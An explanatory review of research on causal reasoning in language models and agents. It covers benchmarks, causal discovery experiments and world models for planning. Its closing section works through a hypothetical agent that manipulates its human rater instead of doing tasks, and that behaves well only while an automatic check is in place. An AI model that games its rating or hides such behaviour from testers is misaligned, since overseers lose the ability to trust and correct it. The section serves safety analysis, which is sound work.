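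The evidence for shortcuts is stronger when models answer without reasoning first. Clarke and colleagues deleted one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from questions for GPT-5.2, apparently with reasoning off. The model got one question right every time, but almost never after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". The model got a nearly identical question right only 8% of the time. These questions required it to combine several probabilities into one, and when it reasoned first, it got 99% of questions of that type right. Some of the fragility may therefore come from doing the arithmetic in one step.

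Clarke and colleagues are right that a high score on CLadder proves little by itself and that researchers should compare models with a simple classifier. But they haven't shown that shortcuts explain the scores of models that reason.

### Chance scores on CounterBench

Clarke and colleagues also argue that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar tests. On CounterBench, the frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%.

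CounterBench has 1,200 counterfactual questions about events with made-up names. In one of them, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv and Splee. The answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. Someone in a hurry would probably say no, because everything seems to depend on Nuv.

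Half of the correct answers are yes, so a model that always answers no scores 50%. Chen and colleagues found that some models gave a single answer throughout, as GPT-4o mini did in four of the five types of question. GPT-4o scored 53% when it answered directly, 76% when prompted to work through a series of causal steps, and 89% with a more detailed procedure that included worked examples. Faulty labels can't explain the low scores, since two PhD students got nearly 98% right on a sample of 200 questions, which took them four hours.

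Clarke and colleagues used a prompt that called for a one-word answer, so it is unsurprising that models that answered directly scored at chance. But the prompt shouldn't prevent a reasoning model from working out the answer first, and GPT-5.5 scored only 50.3% even with reasoning. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.6% for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, and between 77% and 86% for all six frontier models tested. Something else probably went wrong in the test by Clarke and colleagues, perhaps in how they ran the models or recorded the answers, so their chance scores are poor evidence that the models can't answer these questions.

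The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, far above the frontier models in the same test. This suggests that CounterBench has shortcuts too. If the rules in a question contain no "or" and no "not", the answer is no, because removing one of an effect's causes always prevents the effect. A classifier could use these words as clues.

Clarke and colleagues say that the forest's ability transferred to CounterBench. That would be surprising, because the forest was at chance on the CLadder questions that most resemble CounterBench. It's unclear how they trained it for this test, and if they used CounterBench questions, the result doesn't show transfer. The small language models they fine-tuned on CLadder did improve on CounterBench, from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. These models seem to have learned something from CLadder that carried over, though it may only have been not to give the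 same answer every time.

### Stories and real policies

Other tests from 2026 are closer to the way people use language models. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 short texts. For a hospital record, the questions might be what caused a patient's heart damage, what a certain procedure would do, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage. The researchers kept only pairs of events that three language models labeled unrelated without seeing the text, so remembered facts would be little help.

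| | Causes in the text | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Every column uses the same texts, so harder texts can't explain the decline. But the columns differ in more than their place in Pearl's hierarchy. A reader can find the cause in the text, whereas the other two kinds of question are about outcomes that the text doesn't state. In about half of its mistakes on counterfactuals, a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave information that the text didn't support. Some of these mistakes may have been guesses from general knowledge, which is a different failing from confusing causes with correlations.

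Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *InterveneBench*, tested models without giving them a graph. They took 744 published studies of policies such as tax reforms, described each policy and its background to a model, and asked it to design a study that would measure the policy's effect. They scored each design by how closely it matched the published one. On 74 studies from 2025, the best model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 and chose the published method 49.3% of the time.

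That is worse than GPT-5.1 would have done by always choosing difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. The researchers had used this method in 42 of the 74 studies, so always choosing it would match the published method 57% of the time. But the test also has a weakness. There is often more than one good way to study a policy, and a model loses marks for choosing a different one from the researchers, even if its own design would have worked.

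Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 date from 2025, and newer models have overtaken them. Even among recent models, success on one test is a poor predictor of success on another. Wang and colleagues had six models write long answers to open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 65%. DeepSeek V4 Pro came fourth, although it had ranked first of the six on CounterBench.

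### Practice on causal simulators

A program that generates causal questions can be used to train models as well as test them. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write small causal systems as Python code, adding one variable at a time. Running the code gives the correct answer to a question about an intervention or a counterfactual. A model answering these questions has to predict the value of every variable the system determines, so it can't get half of them right by guessing, as it can with yes-or-no questions.

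The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on its own correct solutions to questions about systems whose variables had nonsense names. They then tested it on new systems of the same kind and on systems with medical variables, which it had not seen in training.

| | Nonsense names | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Small model after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
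| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The model improved by 24 points on the kind of system it was trained on and by 13 points on medical systems. It also did better on problems from other sources, such as adapted school mathematics questions. It seems to have learned some general skill, along with much that was specific to its training.

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) reports a larger gain. Its 14-billion-parameter model scored 93.5% on a benchmark that requires exact numerical answers, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3. But the training questions were constructed in the same way as the benchmark's, so the model could have learned the benchmark's patterns, as in the fine-tuning on CLadder. Rewording the questions lowered the average score of the two best training methods to 86%, so the models had learned more than exact phrases.

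Another problem is that the answer key is wrong for an example question in the paper. A variable called "appearance" has a 43.58% chance of being high when traffic congestion is low and a 5.11% chance when congestion is high. The question is whether, in cases of low congestion, high congestion would have made appearance more likely to be high. It would have made this less likely, so the answer should be no. But the answer key subtracts in the wrong order, gets +0.3847, and lists the answer as yes. A model can learn this convention from training, while an untrained model would be marked wrong for answering correctly. On this type of question o3 scored 30%, compared with 84% on average treatment effects. If the error affects the whole type, part of the trained model's lead comes from learning this convention.

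### What a score can show

CLadder gives a language model a causal graph and the associated probabilities. If researchers could rule out shortcuts, a high score would show that the language model can use a causal model it has been given. Richens and Everitt's converse theorem involves the same calculation, going from a causal model to good decisions. Their main theorem is about agents that have learned the causal model themselves, which CLadder doesn't test. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), neither CLadder nor the tests by Kıcıman and colleagues measure whether a language model can tell when the evidence is too weak for a causal conclusion.

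A model may score low because it didn't use an ability it has. GPT-4o rose from 53% to 89% on CounterBench without any change to its weights. Chang and Geng found a similar effect in GPT-5.2, which got 96% of 1,360 causal scenarios right. It corrected 24.5% of its mistakes when told only that its answer was wrong, and 77.6% when they criticised its causal reasoning, for example for ignoring a confounder. They criticised only answers they already knew were wrong, so the result doesn't show that the model would catch such mistakes by itself.

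A system's score with time to reason is therefore a better guide to what it could do with a causal model than its first answer. The most convincing result would be a high score on questions where a simple classifier fails and where changing only the graph changes the answer. Even then, the questions would supply facts that an agent outside the test would have to discover by experiment.

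## Language model agents that must experiment before they act

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), from UC San Diego and Amazon, tests whether language model agents can discover the relevant facts by experiment. Each agent had 15 experiments to find out why output had fallen in a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward, and to recommend a fix. GPT-6 Astra did best, giving both a working fix and a correct explanation in 43% of cases.

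### A failing greenhouse

A hidden causal model determines the result of every experiment in these simulated worlds. Each world has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. The agent sees the name, units, usual level and range of each, along with a report of when the trouble began. Some controls are levers, which act on the cause of the trouble. Others relieve the symptoms, do harm or have no effect.

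In one greenhouse, the irrigation system waters the plants about 12 times a day, although the best rate is 25.6. This leaves the plants short of micronutrients, which damages their leaves and reduces the yield. The agent can't measure the shortage, but it can measure dead leaf tissue, which is a marker of it. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are decoys that correlate with the yield only because of a hidden confounder, the group of plantings a plot belongs to. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without correcting its cause. Setting the irrigation to 25.6 times a day raises the yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

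Chen and colleagues assigned the roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help much. Irrigation, for example, might do nothing in the next greenhouse. The random assignment stops a model from succeeding by recalling facts, but it also makes the test less like ordinary engineering, where experience usually narrows the search.

The agent can measure 400 units (such as plots or patients) as they are, or set any combination of controls on a new batch of 400. It can also write code to analyse the data. At each turn it sees only the latest result and the notes it wrote on the previous turn, so it has to keep track of the evidence itself.

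The score for a fix is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

B(a) = max(0, (U(a) − U(nothing)) / (U(a*) − U(nothing))).

U(a) is the expected value of the true objective under fix a, and a* is the best fix that a search of the hidden model could find. A fix passes if B is at least 0.9. If setting the irrigation to 25.6 is the best fix in the greenhouse, the possible improvement is 350 grams, and a recommendation must achieve at least 315 grams to pass.

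The agent must also name the marker, the decoys and the direction each lever works in. Each of these counts as one item, with partial credit for an incomplete list of decoys, and the explanation passes if the average is at least 0.8. A world with one lever has three items, so an explanation with the wrong marker or direction fails. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if the fix and the explanation both pass.

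### Nine ways for a correlation to mislead

Each world has one of nine causal structures, and in each structure a different fix that someone might choose from correlations alone would fail. The table shows how often three models found a working fix, whether or not they could explain it.

| Structure | Difficulty | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | Something that only correlates with the output looks like its cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
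| Selection | The records leave out some units in a misleading way | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Instrument only | Only one control reaches the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported output but not the true objective | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | The effect is best at a middle dose | 37% | 72% | 61% |
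| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Competing causes | Two separate faults each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another, and there is a second fault | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 cover 540 worlds. The figures for the GPT models come from three attempts at each of 54 worlds, or 18 attempts per structure, so 6% means one success in 18.

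Confounded reversal is easy to reproduce with made-up numbers. Suppose each unit of plant feed adds 20 grams to a plot's yield. Half the plots are strong and half are weak, and the growers have been giving 5 units to each strong plot and 10 to each weak one. The records don't show which plots are weak.

| | Yield of strong plots | Yield of weak plots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current feeding | 900 | 700 | 800 |
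| 5 units for every plot | 900 | 600 | 750 |
| 10 units for every plot | 1,000 | 700 | 850 |

In the records, plots that get more feed yield 200 grams less. An agent that relied on this correlation would cut the feed and lower the yield. One experiment giving every plot 10 units of feed would reveal the mistake.

When only accepted answers are counted, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 32%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%. Scores can vary a lot from run to run. GPT-6.1 Sol got 43%, 22% and 31% on the same worlds. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the best current systems would probably score higher.

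No model fixed more than 6% of the worlds with competing causes or a hidden subtype. Each of these worlds has two faults, and fixing one usually isn't enough to pass. An agent that has found one fix sees the output rise and may stop looking for the other. In three of the hidden-subtype worlds, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right policy for the two groups but didn't fix the other fault, so it's unclear how hard these worlds would be if the agent only had to treat the groups differently.

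### When the question comes ready-made

The same models do much better when someone else chooses the questions. In a second part of the test, Chen and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether one variable affects another, but the agents still had to request their own observations and experiments. Nine of the 17 models got at least 96% right in at least one agent design.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96% and 100% on these questions, depending on the design, but it almost never repaired a failing system. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored between 62% and 94%. Checking a given causal claim therefore seems to be a fairly separate ability from finding the claim that needs checking.

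Some harder questions required a decision. The models did worst when they had to improve one outcome without harming another, and got only about half of those questions right.

### Where investigations stop

Chen and colleagues could treat any experiment as a final answer and grade it using the hidden model, so they could see how far each investigation got. The table gives the share of the 54 worlds in which each language model reached each stage on its first run.

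| | Tested a lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

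The GPT models nearly always found a lever and the right direction. When they failed, they most often had not found a second lever or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 failed early in more worlds, often because it never tried a lever in the direction that helps. Once agents had tested a fix that worked, they recommended it 95% of the time.

Liu, Peng and colleagues traced most errors in *Causal Discovery Bench* to the agents' choice of experiments. The agents had to find the direct causes of an outcome in worlds with no hidden variables. Suppose that heating affects humidity and humidity affects yield. Changing only the heating would be a poor experiment, because the yield would change even if heating had no direct effect on it. To rule out a direct effect, an agent has to hold the humidity fixed while it changes the heating.

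Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did this. With 125 times the budget, it identified the exact set of direct causes in 78% of worlds instead of 17%, but mainly by testing more variables. It could interpret good evidence, though. When Liu, Peng and colleagues gave it the results of controlled experiments, it was right in 14 of 15 worlds, compared with 9 of 15 when the other variables had been free to change. Three other models ran controlled experiments when given a written five-step procedure, but their success rates still ranged from 40% to 87%. GPT-6 Astra was right every time without the procedure.

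Its perfect score there and its 43% on the failing systems probably have to do with what is hidden from the agent in each world. Liu, Peng and colleagues used linear effects and let the agents observe every variable, and a standard statistical procedure succeeded in 299 of 300 trials. *CausalGame* (2026) tested 29 language model agents on 14 games with selection bias, noisy measurements and hidden confounders. The agents consistently failed to recover the causal relations they needed.

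Poor memory explains some of the failures too. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra see its whole history instead of its latest notes, the share of accepted answers rose from 41% to 56%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, went from 4% to 19%, while GPT-6.1 Sol didn't improve. GPT-6 Astra's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but so was the difference between two runs of GPT-6.1 Sol under identical conditions (p = 0.003), so the test may understate how much results vary by chance. Compared with the average of GPT-6 Astra's three ordinary runs, the gain was 13 points.

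### Working fixes with wrong explanations

Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. The figure was above 80% for the two GPT models and about 44% for Claude Opus 5.5. An agent could find that more irrigation raises the yield and still mistake a decoy for the marker of the hidden cause. The fix would still work, but the mistake could matter later, for example if someone monitored the greenhouse using the wrong signal.

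Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, found a similar gap between correct predictions and correct causes. Their agents studied a simulated crystal whose properties affected one another and its resonance frequency. They then had to predict the frequency of a second crystal that followed the same causal model. In worlds with six variables, GPT-5.2 had two ways to gather evidence:

| | Correct predictions | Score for the causal graph (out of 1) |
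|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observations and interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

The agent could see all the other properties of the second crystal, so it needed only the equation for the frequency and could ignore how those properties affected one another. This fits the theorems, in which an agent has to learn only as much of the causal structure as its tasks require. If the task had been to predict the frequency after someone changed the crystal's temperature, the causal links between the other properties could have mattered.

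The agents also stopped experimenting early, leaving about half of their interventions unused whether they succeeded or failed. Those that failed often submitted a causal model that conflicted with their own data. In worlds with four variables, adding a step in which GPT-5-mini checked its causal model against the data raised its share of correct predictions from 48% to 60%.

### A script that tests correlations

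Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple script that repairs the failing systems without a language model. The script measures one batch and ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the output. It tests the top three in both directions, then tries different doses of the best one or two. With the same 15 experiments, it fixed 51% of the 54 worlds, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. On all 540 worlds, the script fixed 53% and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%. Another script first inferred a causal graph from the data and then tested the controls next to the output in that graph. It fixed 46%, and random experiments fixed 13%.

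This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the scripts keep all their data. When GPT-6 Astra kept its full history, it fixed 65% of the worlds. The scripts also did badly at explaining what was wrong. Still, a procedure that starts from correlations and does no causal reasoning solves about half of these problems, which Chen and colleagues designed to defeat correlational reasoning.

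The script succeeds because it uses correlations only to choose which controls to test, and experiments correct the misleading ones. In the plant feed example, feed would rank high because its correlation with yield is strong, though negative. The script would then try both less feed and more, and more would turn out better.

An agent that may experiment can always look for the best intervention by testing each one separately, but *Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) shows that a causal graph makes the search faster. Suppose a farmer can change one thing each season, such as the temperature, the moisture or a soil nutrient. If she knows that these factors affect her crop independently and share no hidden causes with it, she can learn about all of them at once by leaving them alone and recording what happens. With N factors and T seasons, the regret of her final choice (how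 far its expected result falls short of the best option's) shrinks in proportion to √(m/T), where m is 2 if every factor is high half the time and low half the time. Without the graph, it shrinks in proportion to √(N/T). Leaving aside constants and logarithms, a farmer with 50 such factors would need about 25 times as many seasons to reach the same regret if she didn't know the graph.

The farmer has the graph from the start, but an agent that lacks it may do better not to look for it. In *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2025) proved that learning the causes of a reward can conflict with earning it. Suppose a machine has four switches, and an agent may set two at a time. Turning on A and B also turns on C and D, and the machine gives the maximum reward. The agent can keep doing this without ever learning which switches the reward depends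 on. To find out, it would have to try other pairs, which might give no reward. The example is deliberately extreme, and Shahverdikondori and colleagues expect a weaker conflict in ordinary systems, where chance variation provides some of the missing information without any loss of reward. Their result also assumes no hidden variables.

These results are consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which concerns an agent that learns what has changed and must then have a good policy without experimenting. The script starts from scratch in each world and can use up to 6,000 units in its 15 experiments. If something else in the greenhouse changed after the repair, the script would have to start again. It produces a short list of interventions and their results, which is enough to choose the best one on the list.

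An agent seems able to do without much of a causal model when experiments are cheap, safe and quick, but often they aren't. On a real hospital ward, each experiment would involve 400 patients, and some of the controls do harm. An agent that could predict the results would be far more useful there than one that had to try everything.

A causal model should also help when the fix requires a combination of controls. With 25 controls there are 300 pairs, before counting doses, which is too many to test in 15 experiments. An agent that recognised two separate faults could repair each one and then combine the repairs. The script fixed none of the worlds with two faults, and the language models hardly did better. Their success on the other worlds is weak evidence that they reason with a causal model, because the script can match most of it.

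Classical methods had a clearer lead in a test of causal discovery. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, scored agents on how well they recovered the arrows of a hidden graph with a limited number of interventions. A standard algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, and random graphs scored 23.6%. Both language models are well behind current ones, and Deb and colleagues present the results mainly as a check on the benchmark.

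### Why a perfect record can mislead a planner

An agent that can't experiment freely has to plan with whatever model it has. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2027, released October 2026), Song and Cai asked what an explicit causal model adds to agents that work with several connected modules, such as the payment and shipping systems of an online shop.

The obvious alternative is a sequence model, which learns from records what usually follows each action. Suppose half of a shop's orders are for items in stock, but the records don't show which. Express delivery takes 1 day if the item is in stock and 6 days if it isn't. The clerks could see the shelves, so they chose express for 90% of the items in stock and 10% of the others. Then an agent that can't see the shelves takes over and sends everything by express.

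| | Clerks' express orders | Agent's express orders |
|---|---|---|
| Share in stock | 90% | 50% |
| Average delivery time | 1.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Mean squared error of predicting 1.5 days | 2.25 | 10.25 |

The sequence model predicts 1.5 days, which is exactly right for the records, so more records wouldn't change it. But once the agent acts, the prediction is two days too short on average. A causal model would predict 3.5 days and still have a mean squared error of 6.25, because the agent can't tell which items are in stock. The sequence model's error is 10.25, and the extra 4 is the square of the two-day gap.

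Song and Cai proved the general version. If an observational model is as accurate as possible on the records, its mean squared error when the agent acts is at least

the average of (causal prediction − observational prediction)².

The proof is short because predicting the wrong average always adds the square of the gap to the error. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often there is a gap, which can arise if an unrecorded confounder influenced the recorded actions, as with the shop's stock and the delivery robot's battery level.

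Errors of this kind can spread from one module to another. If each day of delay costs the shop 3 dollars in refunds, an agent that expects delivery two days too early will also underestimate the refunds by 6 dollars. The error can grow, shrink or cancel out, depending on how the modules are linked. As Song and Cai gradually strengthened a hidden common cause in a simulation, the sequence model's mean squared error rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed at 0.04.

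### Learning links from actions and responses

Song and Cai's system, Causal Compose, tries to recover the links between modules from what happens after an action. Each module logs its own actions and changes. If the payment module issues a refund and the order's status then changes in another module, the system treats the two events as a possible link. It searches other runs for the same response in the same direction and after a similar delay.

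A second theorem gives the amount of evidence this takes. Let q be the probability that the relevant action happens on a given occasion, and r the probability that the system detects the response. The chance of missing a real link on all of N independent occasions is

(1 − qr)ᴺ.

If q is 0.5 and r is 0.4, the chance after 20 occasions is 0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%. If the action never happens or the response is undetectable, no amount of data will reveal the link.

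The theorem does not limit the number of false links. The method keeps a link after one apparent response, so if an unrelated change follows the action by coincidence 5% of the time, the chance of a false link after 20 occasions is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The checks on direction and delay should remove many false links, but the theorem doesn't establish how many. The method also treats logged actions as interventions. If the log consisted of the clerks' choices, it would contain the same confounding that misled the sequence model.

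Causal Compose then uses the links to supervise the agent. When the language model proposes an action, the system checks whether the action's prerequisites are in place and predicts its effects on other modules. If the system finds a conflict, the language model has to revise the action. After the action is carried out, the system compares the result with its prediction and passes any difference to the language model for the next step.

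### Gains in some environments and not in others

Song and Cai tested agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld and on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. One version of the agent received the true causal graph but did not use the full Causal Compose system.

| Tasks completed | No world model | Sequence model | True causal graph | Causal Compose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
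| Household | 42% | 37% | 43% | 50% |
| Shop | 38% | 33% | 52% | 55% |
| Airline | 18% | 33% | 24% | 39% |

The true graph helped most in the shop. On household tasks it made almost no difference: agents scored 42.5% with it and 41.8% with no world model. On airline tasks the agent with the true graph did worse than the one with the sequence model. Causal Compose came first in all three, but its graph can't have been more accurate than the true one, so at least part of its advantage must come from how it presents and applies the information, for example by checking prerequisites. The comparison didn't include a sequence model with the same checks, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain is due to causal knowledge.

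Another experiment on the customer service tasks supports this reading. Highlighting the current goal for an agent that already had the true graph raised its success rate from 45% to 75%.

The gains elsewhere were smaller. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the score rose from 14.8 with a sequence model to 17.7 with a causal one, and the agent needed 42% fewer calls to the language model. On API-Bank, where agents use software tools, success rose from 3.6% to 4.6% with recovered causal links and to 5.7% with the true graph.

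These comparisons are also fairly small. Many of the shop and airline scores are exact multiples of 1/21, which suggests that each is based on about 21 tasks. One more success would then add nearly 5 points. Song and Cai describe most of the agent results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

An accurate model may be no help if the agent doesn't know when to consult it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let agents try out actions in a simulator before acting for real. The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator gave the correct result of every action, so any failure to benefit was due to the agent. Most of the nine models did slightly worse on average when they could use the simulator. Across these and some visual reasoning tasks, certain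 agents used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents often misread or misapplied the results when they did. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Only the newest, the GPT-5 family, did not do worse on average, so later models may well make better use of such a simulator.

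## An agent that can influence its own rating: what makes a causal model dangerous

A causal model can also help an agent do something that nobody wants. For example, an agent might receive a series of tasks from a person who rates the results. On each task, the agent can either do the work or spend its time influencing the rater. One task in five is hard, but the agent can't see which ones.

If the agent does the work, it finishes 20% of the hard tasks and 80% of the easy ones, and the rater gives a high rating to the finished tasks only. If the agent influences the rater, it finishes nothing but gets a high rating on 50% of the hard tasks and 95% of the easy ones. (Perhaps people look more closely at the results of hard tasks.)

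The agent has the records of an earlier system that could see how hard each task was. That system influenced the rater on every hard task and did the work on every easy one. In 1,000 tasks, it got 640 high ratings from the 800 it worked on and 100 from the other 200, so

P(high | work) = 640/800 = 0.80

P(high | influence) = 100/200 = 0.50.

These observational predictions favour work. But difficulty is a confounder, because it affected both the earlier system's choices and its ratings. The new agent can't see the difficulty, so whichever action it chooses, it will face the usual mix of hard and easy tasks:

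P(high | do(work)) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

P(high | do(influence)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86.

The interventional predictions favour influence. Nobody could calculate them from the records alone, because the records contain no examples of work on hard tasks or influence on easy ones. An agent would have to get the missing figures from experiments or from general knowledge about how people judge work.

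### Five systems

The table compares five systems that could face this choice. Both planners have a correct causal model.

| | Choice | High ratings | Finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks ratings, using observational predictions | Work | 68% | 68% |
| Causal planner that seeks ratings | Influence | 86% | 0% |
| Causal planner that seeks finished tasks | Work | 68% | 68% |
| Causal model that only answers questions | None | – | – |
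| Trial-and-error learner that seeks ratings | Influence | 86% | 0% |

The observational system and the rating-seeking planner have the same objective and the same options, and differ only in what they know. The planner knows more, and it does no work. In this comparison, causal knowledge does turn a harmless system into a harmful one.

However, the observational system is harmless only by luck. If the earlier system had worked on the hard tasks and influenced the rater on the easy ones, the records would show high ratings for 20% of the tasks it worked on and 95% of the tasks where it influenced the rater. The observational system would then choose to influence the rater too. Withholding a causal model is a poor way to keep a system safe, because its mistakes will depend on what happened to be in its data.

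The two planners differ only in their objectives. They use the same causal model, as Richens and Everitt's converse theorem allows. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) also treats prediction and planning as separate tasks.

If asked, the question-answering system would report that influencing the rater brings more high ratings than doing the work. It wouldn't act on this, because it has no objective and no way to reach the rater. Some researchers want to build systems like this, but a person could still use the answer to do harm. If developers trained the system to get high ratings for its answers, answering would become an action, and the system could face the same choice between doing the work and influencing the rater.

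The learner has no model of raters or tasks. It starts by choosing at random and keeps an average of the ratings that follow each action. After trying each action 100 times, it will almost certainly have found that influence gets higher ratings. Its averages are correct interventional predictions, because its choice of action doesn't depend on how hard the tasks are. But they cover only two actions in one environment, and the learner has no information about why influence raises ratings.

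The learner is therefore an example of a system that can learn to manipulate its rater without a causal model of that rater. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, leave open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to interfere with its own reward, and remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". They mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence their users' emotions to get more likes. If this is true, the algorithms probably learned to do so by trial and error.

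### When an automatic check replaces the rater

Now suppose a program replaces the rater and gives a high rating only if the agent finished the task. Trying to influence the rating then never earns a high one, while working on the task still does 68% of the time.

A planner that is told about the change can update its model and switch from influence to work on the next task. The learner continues to use influence until enough failures have lowered its average for influence below 0.68. If it has tried influence 1,000 times and weighs every attempt equally, this takes 265 failures. If it gives each new result a weight of 10% and the old average a weight of 90%, it takes three. A fast learner may therefore behave much like a planner, although it still has to fail before it changes.

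If the human rater comes back, the rating-seeking planner immediately goes back to influencing its rating. While the automatic check is in place, it chooses the same actions as the planner that seeks finished tasks, so its good behaviour during that time was no evidence that its objective had changed.

Causal knowledge lets an agent predict what will happen in situations it hasn't tried. This makes the agent more useful, since it can adapt without repeated failures, but it also removes a warning sign for developers. An agent that learns by trial and error has to influence raters many times before it comes to prefer doing so, and its developers could find those attempts in its training records. An agent that plans with a causal model might influence a rater for the first time after its developers have finished testing it.

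### Incentives and intentions

Causal influence diagrams let designers look for such problems before building the agent. In the rating example, one path runs from the agent's action to the rating through the finished task, and another runs through the rater's opinion. *Agent Incentives*, the 2021 paper that also discussed the recommendation system, defines an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over a variable if it could gain utility by controlling that variable. This is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility.

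For the rating-seeking planner, such a path runs through the rater's opinion. The planner that seeks finished tasks has no such path through the rater's opinion, because its utility is the finished task, which that opinion doesn't affect. The automatic check also removes the incentive by cutting the arrow from the rater's opinion to the rating.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish that there is one, as Everitt and colleagues point out in their paper on reward tampering. If the planner could get high ratings through influence on only 60% of the easy tasks, its overall rate would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 58%, and it would do the work instead, even though the diagram would be the same.

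The incentive is also a fact about the situation, and an agent may not respond to it. Like the planner, the observational system could get more high ratings through influence, but its predictions favour leaving the ratings alone. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes a related point about designing agents, which is that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behaviour if it doesn't enter the agent's decision problem.

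In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define what it means for an agent to *intend* an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. But he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

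Under this definition, the rating-seeking planner intends to sway the rater, because doing the work would be at least as good for the planner if it were guaranteed to sway the rater as often as influence does. Leaving the task unfinished is only a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car. If doing the work were guaranteed to leave the task unfinished, work would be worse than before, and the planner would still choose influence.

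The definition depends on the agent's own causal model. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can't intend an outcome it doesn't believe it can affect. The learner has no representation of the rater's opinion, so by this definition it doesn't intend to sway anyone, yet it sways raters exactly as often as the planner does. A system can therefore do this kind of harm without intending it, though intention may matter for deciding whom to blame or predicting what an agent will do next.

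They also give a version of the definition that an observer can test without looking inside the agent. The observer fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. Suppose both planners are working under the automatic check, and someone announces that every task will get a high rating whatever happens. The rating-seeking planner no longer has a reason to work, while the other planner carries on. Ward and colleagues proved that this test agrees with the definition based on the agent's beliefs, provided the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The observer doesn't need to know the agent's utility function, which is an advantage over the procedure for extracting a causal model from an agent's bets.

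The test gave a sensible result for an agent that played CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During the agent's training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put a coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it didn't intend to get the coin. Agents that had trained with coins in many places changed course. The two kinds of agent would have behaved alike in the original levels, much as the two planners do under the automatic check.

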